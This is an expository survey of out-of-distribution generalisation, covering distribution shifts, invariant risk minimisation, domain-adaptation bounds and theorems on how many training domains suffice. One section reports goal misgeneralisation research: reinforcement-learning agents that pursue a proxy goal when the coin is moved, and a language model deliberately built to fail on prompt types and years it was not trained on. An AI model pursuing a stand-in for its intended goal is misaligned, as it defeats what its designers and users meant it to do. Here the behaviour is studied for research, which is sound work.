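# Generalising beyond the training distribution: causal, invariant and meta-learning methods and what they assume

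## Training domains, test domains and how they can differ

Machine-learning models find regularities in a set of examples and use them to make predictions about new cases. Out-of-distribution generalisation deals with new cases that come from a different source than the examples. For instance, a diagnostic model may be trained on scans from three hospitals and used in a fourth, or a model of electricity demand may be fitted to past years and used to forecast the next. Researchers call each source a domain, or an environment, and treat it as a probability distribution over pairs of an input $X$ (the scan) and a target $Y$ (the diagnosis). Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data.

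The loss of accuracy can be large. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from ten motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photographs from those cameras and from nine others. It misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the training locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both test sets, so unfamiliar animals probably do not explain the difference.

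### Risk and empirical risk minimisation

Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution $P(X,Y)$, an assumption usually shortened to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Take a predictor $f$ and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ that measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared error. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss,

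$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

Nobody can compute this, because $P$ is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training, replaces the expectation with an average over the $n$ training examples and picks the predictor that makes the average smallest:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

As $n$ grows, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, and a predictor with a low training error will also do well on fresh data from $P$. This guarantee covers only data from $P$. With several domains, each domain $e$ has its own risk $R^e(f)$, and ERM pools the data. More examples from the training domains give a better estimate of the risk in those domains but do not establish the risk in another. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, add that ERM uses every correlation that lowers the training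 error, including those that will not hold elsewhere.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons.

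Under label shift, the targets become more or less common while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms do not change. Suppose 90% of infected people cough, as do 10% of uninfected people. If one person in ten is infected, someone with a cough has a 50% chance of being infected (0.09 out of 0.09 + 0.09). If one in a hundred is infected, the chance is about 8% (0.009 out of 0.009 + 0.099). Label shift therefore also changes $P(Y\mid X)$, but we can calculate the change from the new prevalence.

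Concept shift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ itself, with no such stable factor to rely on. For example, the word for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States, and the same patient may receive a different diagnosis after psychiatrists revise the criteria. Some authors use the term only when $P(X)$ stays fixed, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) applies it mainly to new classes, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

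Which shift to expect depends partly on the direction of causation and partly on the type of data. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the inputs cause the target, and label shift when the target causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in $P(X)$ are more common in computer vision, because people label pictures consistently, whereas shifts in $P(Y\mid X)$ are more common in tabular data, because tables leave out relevant variables. For example, if a table lists age and schooling but not the local cost of living, the relation between income and the listed columns will differ between regions even if the economy works the same way in all of them.

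Real shifts mix these kinds, and separating them is harder than the definitions suggest. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value where the inputs of the two domains do not overlap. The measure compares $P(Y\mid X=x)$ in both domains at the same $x$. Outside the support of the training inputs (the region in which the training distribution produces data) there is nothing on the training side to compare. Their remedy is to pair test inputs with nearby training inputs, using the cheapest way of moving one cloud of points onto the other, and to compare the targets within each pair. They then prove a bound:

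$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + a\cdot(\text{covariate shift}) + b\cdot(\text{concept shift}).$$

Here $a$ reflects how steeply the predictor and the loss respond to a change in the input, and $b$ how steeply the loss responds to a change in the target. Chen and Xia applied the bound to a public contest in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict the heat stability of enzymes from unseen families. They used 60 families for training and 120 as separate test domains, and attributed the failure to a large concept shift. This attribution is uncertain because the paired inputs are close but not identical, so a steep relation between input and target would also be measured as concept shift, even if it were the same in both domains.

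### Access to the test domain

The options for handling a shift depend on what data from the test domain is available beforehand. In domain generalisation, there is none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define the task as learning from labelled data in several training domains and predicting in an unseen one. For example, a company may ship a diagnostic model to hospitals from which it has no data.

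Domain adaptation allows some data from the test domain, usually without labels. The fourth hospital might send a thousand scans but no diagnoses. Those scans show how $P(X)$ has changed. Under pure covariate shift, that is enough to correct for the change by giving more weight to the training scans that resemble the new hospital's, if there are any. Finding out whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed requires diagnoses as well.

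Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly, usually from a few labelled examples, such as twenty diagnosed scans. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which each task has a support set for adapting the model and a query set for scoring the result, and all tasks come from a single distribution. Some researchers also use meta-learning for domain generalisation, with a simulated shift in each training episode and no examples from the test domain. Comparisons between methods are fair only if the methods had the same access to the test domain, because a method given scans from the fourth hospital should beat one given none.

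### Spurious features

The standard example of what goes wrong comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training images stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target changes in other domains. Beery and colleagues had already shown a real case, in which a commercial image-tagging service identified a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence but tagged a picture of a cow by the sea with "water" and "beach" and no cow.

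The move from pasture to beach can be covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which features one considers. It is covariate shift if the features are the whole picture, since a cow on sand is still a cow, but concept shift if the only feature is the background colour, because the relation between that colour and the label has changed. Arjovsky and colleagues build on this difference. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green and 90% in another's, the variation is a sign that the background is unreliable. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures hides this variation.

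Current image models still depend on backgrounds, though unevenly. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to place photographed objects from 33 classes in 20 different settings each. The accuracy of one version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, fell by 23.78 percentage points on average. Three classes lost more than 50 points and three others almost nothing. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues traced each error on the edited pictures to the image regions behind it, the background accounted for only 15.6% of errors. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, accounted for far more. These findings are compatible because editing may alter the object as well as its surroundings, and an unfamiliar setting can make an object harder to recognise without the model mistaking the setting for evidence. The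 share of background-driven errors rose to between 28% and 51% across 18 variants of CLIP when the object was small in the frame.

The wildlife camera results support the same conclusion. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error fell from 41.04% to 19.56% at new locations, but it also fell from 19.06% to 8.14% at familiar ones. Even with most of the background removed, the error was still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones.

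### Structural equations and interventions

To say which relations survive a change of domain, many researchers turn to the theory of causation. A structural equation model describes how each variable gets its value:

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{Pa}(X_i), N_i).$$

$\mathrm{Pa}(X_i)$ is the set of causal parents (direct causes) of $X_i$, and $N_i$ is random noise. The arrow shows the direction of causation. For example, altitude affects air temperature, but heating the air on a mountain does not change the mountain's altitude.

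An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and leaves the others as they were. Each intervention produces a new distribution, and so a new domain. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that creates no causal loops, leaves the average of $Y$ given its parents unchanged and keeps the noise in $Y$ within a finite range. The equations of the other variables may change without limit.

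### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with three variables, here with the variances set to 10, 10 and 1:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1,\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y,\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent with mean zero; $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10, and $N_2$ has variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to dust, $Y$ the damage to the lungs, and $X_2$ a scan score that measures the damage with a small error. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

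The variances of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ are 10, 20 and 21. The covariance of $X_1$ with $Y$ is 10, of $X_1$ with $X_2$ also 10, and of $X_2$ with $Y$ 20. Least squares chooses the coefficients in $\hat Y = aX_1 + bX_2$ so that the error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which requires

$$10a + 10b = 10, \qquad 10a + 21b = 20.$$

Subtracting gives $11b = 10$, so $b = 10/11$ and $a = 1/11$. The error of this two-feature rule is

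$$Y - \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 - \tfrac{10}{11}(Y+N_2) = \tfrac{1}{11}N_Y - \tfrac{10}{11}N_2,$$

and its mean square is $(10 + 100)/121 \approx 0.91$. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1, an error of $N_Y$ and a mean squared error of 10. ERM with both features available will therefore rely on the scan score, and in this domain it is right to: the error is eleven times smaller.

Now suppose a new hospital's scanner codes the score the other way round, so that $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + N_2$. The error of the two-feature rule becomes

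$$Y - \tfrac{1}{11}X_1 - \tfrac{10}{11}(-Y+N_2) = \tfrac{1}{11}\left(20X_1 + 21N_Y - 10N_2\right),$$

with mean square $(4000 + 4410 + 100)/121 = 8510/121 \approx 70.3$. Predicting zero for every patient would give 20, the variance of $Y$, so the rule is now much worse than no information at all. The rule $\hat Y = X_1$ still has an error of 10, because the intervention left the equations for $X_1$ and $Y$ alone.

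Even a milder change shows that the best rule using the scan score differs between domains. If $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 20 instead of 10, the best two-feature coefficients move to 1/21 and 20/21. (In general they are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$; Arjovsky and colleagues print $\sigma$ where they mean the variance $\sigma^2$.) When $X_1$ is the only feature, its best coefficient is 1 in all of these domains. That makes $\hat Y = X_1$ an invariant predictor, one built on features for which the same rule is optimal in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation searches for such features. The error of an invariant predictor can still change between domains, and here it doubles to 20 with the noisier $Y$.

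### Three goals

Which of the two rules is better depends on what one wants from the whole collection of possible domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out three answers. Two of them need a meta-distribution $\mathbb{Q}$, an assumed distribution from which the domains themselves are drawn. One can minimise the average risk over domains,

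$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim \mathbb{Q}}\,R^e(f),$$

or seek the lowest level $t$ that the risk stays within in at least a share $\alpha$ of domains,

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim \mathbb{Q}}\{R^e(f)\le t\}\ge \alpha,$$

or minimise the worst-case risk over a stated set $\mathcal{E}$ of possible domains,

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ R^e(f).$$

Suppose one hospital in ten has the reversed scanner and the rest match the training data. The two-feature rule then has an average risk of $0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 70.3 \approx 7.9$, which is lower than the $X_1$ rule's risk of 10. The $X_1$ rule has the lower average risk once more than about 13% of hospitals have reversed scanners. If low risk in 90% of hospitals is enough, the two-feature rule is again better, with a risk of 0.91 compared with 10. If $\alpha$ is raised to 95%, its risk becomes 70.3 and the $X_1$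 rule is better, as it is in the worst case. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains every possible intervention on $X_2$, including a broken scanner that always reports a million, any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the worst-case risk infinite.

Eastwood and colleagues object to optimising average performance across domains because a predictor can do well on average and still fail badly in many domains. They object to optimising for the worst case because it sacrifices accuracy to guard against domains that may never occur. Solving the worst-case problem from a few training domains also requires restricting how the other domains may differ. Their own compromise between the two has a drawback too, since estimating the risk in the worst 5% of hospitals takes data from many hospitals.

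A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the worst group. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report results on Waterbirds, a test with pictures of land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds. Without any training on the task, CLIP classified 74.5% of the pictures correctly on average, but only 51.3% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, scored 72.4% and 50.9%.

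## Why a method must assume something about the test domain

Data from the training domains cannot show how a rule will behave elsewhere, because rules that agree on all of those data may disagree on everything else. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic demonstration in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. The same observations therefore support predicting either that emeralds will be green in 2031 or that they will be blue.

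Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on vocabulary. In English, defining "grue" requires a date, because it means green until 2030 and blue from then on. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green from then on. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" is the word that requires a date, because it means grue until 2030 and bleen from then on.

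Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the riddle to image classification. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training picture. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $p$ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule outputs $x$. Another rule outputs $x \oplus p$, the "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The rules agree when $p=0$, but when the pixel is yellow, the second rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. More pictures with red pixels would not distinguish the rules, and a network can represent either one about equally easily. Nobody expects a real network to fail in this way, and the reason must be that the training procedure selects the intended rule over others that fit the same data.

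David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Take ten possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and suppose the training data cover seven of them. There are eight ways to label the other three, and all eight fit the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for those three inputs, it gets an average of 1.5 right over the eight labellings, the same as tossing a coin. For any number of inputs, no learner beats another on unseen inputs when results are averaged over all possible labellings. Real problems are nothing like a random draw from all labellings, so some learners do better than others in practice, but only because their built-in assumptions happen to suit the problem.

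### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known attempt to say what the two domains must share comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a learner that chooses a rule $h$ from a class $H$, where each rule labels inputs 0 or 1 and the risk is the probability of a wrong label. For every rule in the class,

$$R^{\text{test}}(h)\ \le\ R^{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda .$$

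The first term is the error in the training domain, which ERM makes small. The second measures the divergence between the domains. Take two rules from $H$ and compare how often they disagree in each domain; half the divergence is the largest gap that any pair produces:

$$\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} = \sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_{\text{train}}[h(X)\neq h'(X)]-\Pr_{\text{test}}[h(X)\neq h'(X)]\right|.$$

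The last term is the best joint error, $\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\,[R^{\text{train}}(h)+R^{\text{test}}(h)]$. If it is large, no single rule in the class does well in both domains. If the training error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.10 and the best joint error is 4%, the test error is at most 19%.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest joint error. Where $h$ is wrong in the test domain, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. Their disagreement rate in the test domain exceeds the rate in the training domain by at most half the divergence. In the training domain they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

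Estimating the divergence requires no labels. One can train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence. If the best classifier in a suitable class misclassifies 40% of the inputs from each domain, half the divergence is $1-0.4-0.4=0.2$, plus a correction that shrinks as the samples grow. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on labels in the test domain.

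This matters for methods that try to shrink the divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes domain-adversarial learning, in which one network learns features that are useful for the task but hide the input's domain from a second network, which is trained to predict the domain from those features. Hiding the domain lowers the divergence, the second term of the bound. It can also raise $\lambda$, for example if the domain carries information about the label or the domains need different rules, and nobody would notice the increase without test labels.

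The bound can also be useless when transfer is easy. In the pixel example, "cat" and "cat XOR pixel" never disagree in training and always disagree once the pixel is yellow. Half the divergence is then 1, its maximum, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. Yet the best joint error is zero, since "cat" is right in both domains. The bound is this loose because it covers every rule in the class, including "cat XOR pixel", which has no error in training and 100% error in the test domain. If $H$ contained only rules that ignore the pixel, a change of pixel would add nothing to the divergence. The divergence between two domains therefore depends on which rules the learner might pick.

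### What no method can guarantee without test labels

A small divergence and a small joint error together guarantee a low test error, provided the training error is also low. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that both are needed for this guarantee, even when covariate shift holds. Their results cover every method that sees labelled examples from the training domain and unlabelled ones from the test domain, however many it gets of each.

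One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence alone cannot guarantee low error on the test domain. Its construction can be illustrated with 200 evenly spaced points on a line. The training domain consists of the 100 odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the test domain consists of the 100 even-numbered points. The rules are thresholds, which label everything below a cut-off 1 and everything above it 0. Two thresholds disagree on the stretch between their cut-offs, and the numbers of odd and even points in any stretch differ by at most one, so half the divergence is only 0.01. Covariate shift holds automatically because no point occurs in both domains. But the even points might all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the learner receives the same data either way. Its test error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.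 The best joint error is zero in the first case and close to 1 in the second, but the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small joint error are not enough to guarantee low test error. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. All test inputs lie above 0.9. If the method must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, ERM puts the cut-off at 0.7 and is wrong only on the training inputs above 0.9. If the test labels are 1, ERM gets every test input wrong, while giving enough extra weight to the training examples above 0.9 moves the cut-off to 1 and gets every test input right. If the test labels are 0, these results are reversed. The best joint error is low in both cases (0.2 and 0.1), and the training data and unlabelled test inputs are the same, so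 no method can tell the cases apart. The second case violates covariate shift as described here, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues repair this by interleaving training and test points above 0.9, as in the previous construction.

Reweighting therefore needs more than covariate shift. Either the same inputs must appear in both domains, or similar inputs must have similar labels. No two hospital scans are identical, so any pattern of diagnoses in the fourth hospital is formally compatible with covariate shift. In practice, reweighting relies on the assumption that similar scans have similar diagnoses.

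Overlap between the domains is not always enough. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can happen even when every part of the test domain is at least half as common in training, the divergence is zero, and some rule in a small class makes no errors in the test domain.

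For example, suppose half of all possible patients are ill, the training hospital sees all kinds, and the new hospital sees only the ill half or only the healthy half. The class has two rules, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy", and one of them is correct for every patient at the new hospital. If nothing else links the patients to one another, the learner can tell which rule is right only when the same patient appears in both samples, so the samples must be larger when there are more possible patients. Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the test domain, which are usually easy to collect.

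### A guarantee for rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues obtain a guarantee by limiting how many features a rule may use. They begin with the weight ratio between two distributions, an idea from earlier work on domain adaptation:

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\ \Pr_{\text{test}}[E]\ge\epsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{\text{train}}[E]}{\Pr_{\text{test}}[E]} .$$

Here $E$ ranges over all sets of inputs that make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of the test domain. If the ratio is one half, any kind of input that makes up 10% of the test domain makes up at least 5% of the training domain. A rule that makes many errors in the test domain then makes a fair number in training too, and enough training examples will expose it. This argument assumes that the class contains the true rule for both domains, whereas in the hospital case above the class had a good rule only for the new hospital.

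Applied to whole inputs, the weight ratio is too strict. Pictures with a yellow pixel never occur in the training data of the cat example, so the ratio is zero. The sparsity theorem applies it only to the features that matter. Let each input have $n$ features, and call a rule $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Write $\mathrm{Feat}(h)$ for the features that $h$ uses, and $f$ for the true rule, which must itself be $k$-sparse. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the permitted rules on $k$ features, meaning the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the number of training examples is at least

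$$m \ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{r\,\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta r\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$ in every test domain whose weight ratio on the features $A=\mathrm{Feat}(h)\cup\mathrm{Feat}(f)$ is at least $r$. If the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in both domains, $r$ is 1 and the number of examples is of order $(d+k\log n)/\epsilon$, leaving aside the last logarithm. All other features may change in any way.

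The proof uses the fact that whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$. If those features have the same distribution in the test domain as in training, disagreement is equally rare in both. The term $k\log n$ arises because we don't know in advance which features matter, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them. It stays small even with many features. For $k=10$ and natural logarithms, it is about 69 with a thousand features and 138 with a million.

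The theorem's guarantee requires the domains to match on the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule. In the cat example, the mix of cats and dogs may be the same in both domains, so the true rule's only feature keeps its distribution. "Cat XOR pixel" still fits every training picture but fails on every test picture, because it also uses the pixel, whose distribution did change. This rule is allowed when $k$ is 2, but the theorem guarantees that it will work only where the pixel keeps its old distribution. Two rules that fit the same data can therefore have guarantees for different test domains. Users can see which features the learned rule depends on but usually don't know which ones the true rule depends on, so they can check only part of the condition.

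When labels are noisy or no rule in the class is perfect, the bound on the test error becomes $(\mathrm{opt}+\lambda)/r+\epsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. This bound again includes the best joint error $\lambda$, which cannot be estimated without test labels.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. If the features are the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire, "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" depends on one feature and the grue version on two. If the second feature is replaced by one that equals it until 2030 and its opposite afterwards, the grue version needs one feature and the ordinary version needs two. This is Goodman's reply in another form. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending the theorem to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the features, so that rotating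 the coordinates makes no difference. However, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log n$, and the grue feature is not a linear combination of the original ones, so someone still has to decide which features count as basic. A preference for few features can also favour the wrong rule. If "green background" is one feature and the shape of a cow takes fifty, the sparsest rule that fits the pastures and deserts is the spurious one.

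A test on census data gives some idea of how much sparsity can matter. Aaronson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 2024 data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to data from Texas. They varied a penalty that sets the weights of less useful columns to zero.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy in Texas |
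|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy here is averaged over the two income classes. Increasing the number of columns from 102 to 702 lowered accuracy in Texas by more than nine points but hardly changed it on held-out data from California, so the California data would not have revealed the drop. The larger models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states, which is consistent with the theory. However, the experiment did not check the theorem's condition, which concerns the joint distribution and the unknown true rule. Part of the drop may come from categories that exist only in California, since their columns were zero for everyone in Texas.

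### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The same ambiguity affects reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a stand-in for the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of each level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as "cat" and "cat XOR pixel"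 had fitted every training picture.

Further tests narrowed down what the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so it was not simply heading for the wall. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze game required more variation, as agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

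Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.01 of the average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may well produce such an agent. They propose minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result on the same levels. An adversary picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, and these include the revealing ones while the agent ignores the coin. An agent within 0.01 of the optimum on this objective is within 0.01 of the best possible reward under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, current methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training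 but sometimes still failed. The guarantee assumes that the revealing levels are available for training and that their reward is correct.

Without such levels, the outcome depends on the agent's inbuilt preferences, which are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used the same training algorithm, also in mazes, but found that agents usually followed shape over colour. They trained 108 agents to seek either one object or two in succession. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences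 from the first stage of training often persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could change the result considerably.

Experience of the test levels can help even without rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent pursued the coin after it continued to learn in levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, though it received no reward information there. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the right-hand end are different things, but not which of the two the designers wanted it to reach, so the preference for the coin must have come from the method.

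Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model that fails in this way. They first taught a small model to answer as one of two characters, chosen at random. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on type A prompts then raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 but lowered it on type B from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were the same. The model now answered as Alice almost every time. The result is artificial because neither character answered both types of prompt, so training could not select one that did. In another version, which used years as labels, training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks but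 left the model weak on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. This closely resembles grue, with a rule that changes at a date the training data have not yet reached.

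## Collecting training domains: how many and how different

With several training domains, we can make an assumption about where domains come from instead of about one particular test domain. Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), treated domains the way ordinary learning theory treats examples, as independent draws from a single distribution. Jonathan Baxter had introduced this two-stage model in 1997 for learning across tasks, and meta-learning makes the same assumption about its tasks.

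### Domains as draws from a meta-distribution

The original application was the analysis of blood samples. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell, and an expert marks the cells of the type needed for a diagnosis. Each patient is a domain and each cell an example. In a longer version of the work, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) explain that a common source is plausible here because nearly every cell type tends to be high or low on the same properties in everyone, although measurements differ between patients for biological and technical reasons.

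In the model, the meta-distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ produces $N$ training domains, each supplies $n$ labelled examples, and the test domain is one more independent draw from $\mathbb{Q}$. For the kind of predictor that Blanchard and colleagues recommend, and at a fixed level of confidence, the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss in a new domain is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

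More examples per domain reduce the sampling error within domains, but not the error from having sampled few domains. Suppose a model's error rate averages 10% over all hospitals, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between hospitals, and we estimate this average from 10,000 labelled scans. If the scans come from 5 hospitals, the standard error of the estimate is 2.7 points, and a million scans from the same hospitals would leave it at 2.7. If the 10,000 scans come from 100 hospitals, it is 0.7.

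The predictor of Blanchard and colleagues also uses the unlabelled inputs of the new domain, so it counts here as domain adaptation. It works best when the distribution of the inputs reveals how to label them. Experts rely on this when they label cells from scatter plots of the measurements.

The meta-distribution gives guarantees only for new domains of the same kind. Guarantees for urban teaching hospitals do not extend to a rural clinic. They may not hold for future years either, because a forecast year comes after every training year and, if the data have a trend, is not a random draw from the same source. Training domains may also not be independent. Ten hospitals in one chain, with the same scanners and protocols, carry less information than ten unrelated ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*,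 keep the meta-distribution but also limit how far a test domain may lie from the average of all domains, because they consider unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible.

### The domain shattering dimension

A rule can have a low average error and still fail in many domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) therefore aim for an error of at most $\tau$ in nearly all new domains. The only assumption they make about how the domains are related is that some rule in the class $H$ has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, where $\alpha$ is now a difference in error rather than a share of domains.

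The number of training domains needed depends on how freely the rules can succeed in some domains while failing in others. A set $S$ of domains is shattered if, for every subset $T\subseteq S$, the class contains a rule $h_T$ with

$$R^e(h_T)<\tau-\alpha\ \text{ for } e\in T,\qquad R^e(h_T)>\tau\ \text{ for } e\in S\setminus T.$$

The domain shattering dimension $D$ is the size of the largest shattered set. Within such a set, a rule's success in some domains does not indicate whether it will succeed in the others.

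For example, suppose each patient has a blood score from 0 to 3, and each rule classifies patients as ill if their score reaches a threshold. At hospital A, 40% of patients score 2 and are ill. At hospital B, 20% score 1 and are ill, and 20% score 3 and are healthy. All other patients at both hospitals score 0 and are healthy. With $\tau=30\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, a rule passes if its error is below 25% and fails if its error is above 30%.

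| Threshold | Error at A | Error at B | Passes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | both |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | A only |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | neither |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | B only |

All four combinations occur, so the two hospitals form a shattered set. No learner could distinguish threshold 1 from threshold 2 using data from A alone.

Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse a learner that picks the rule with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains, given enough data to estimate each error well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains in which this rule's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

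$$\frac{D\log^2 N+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

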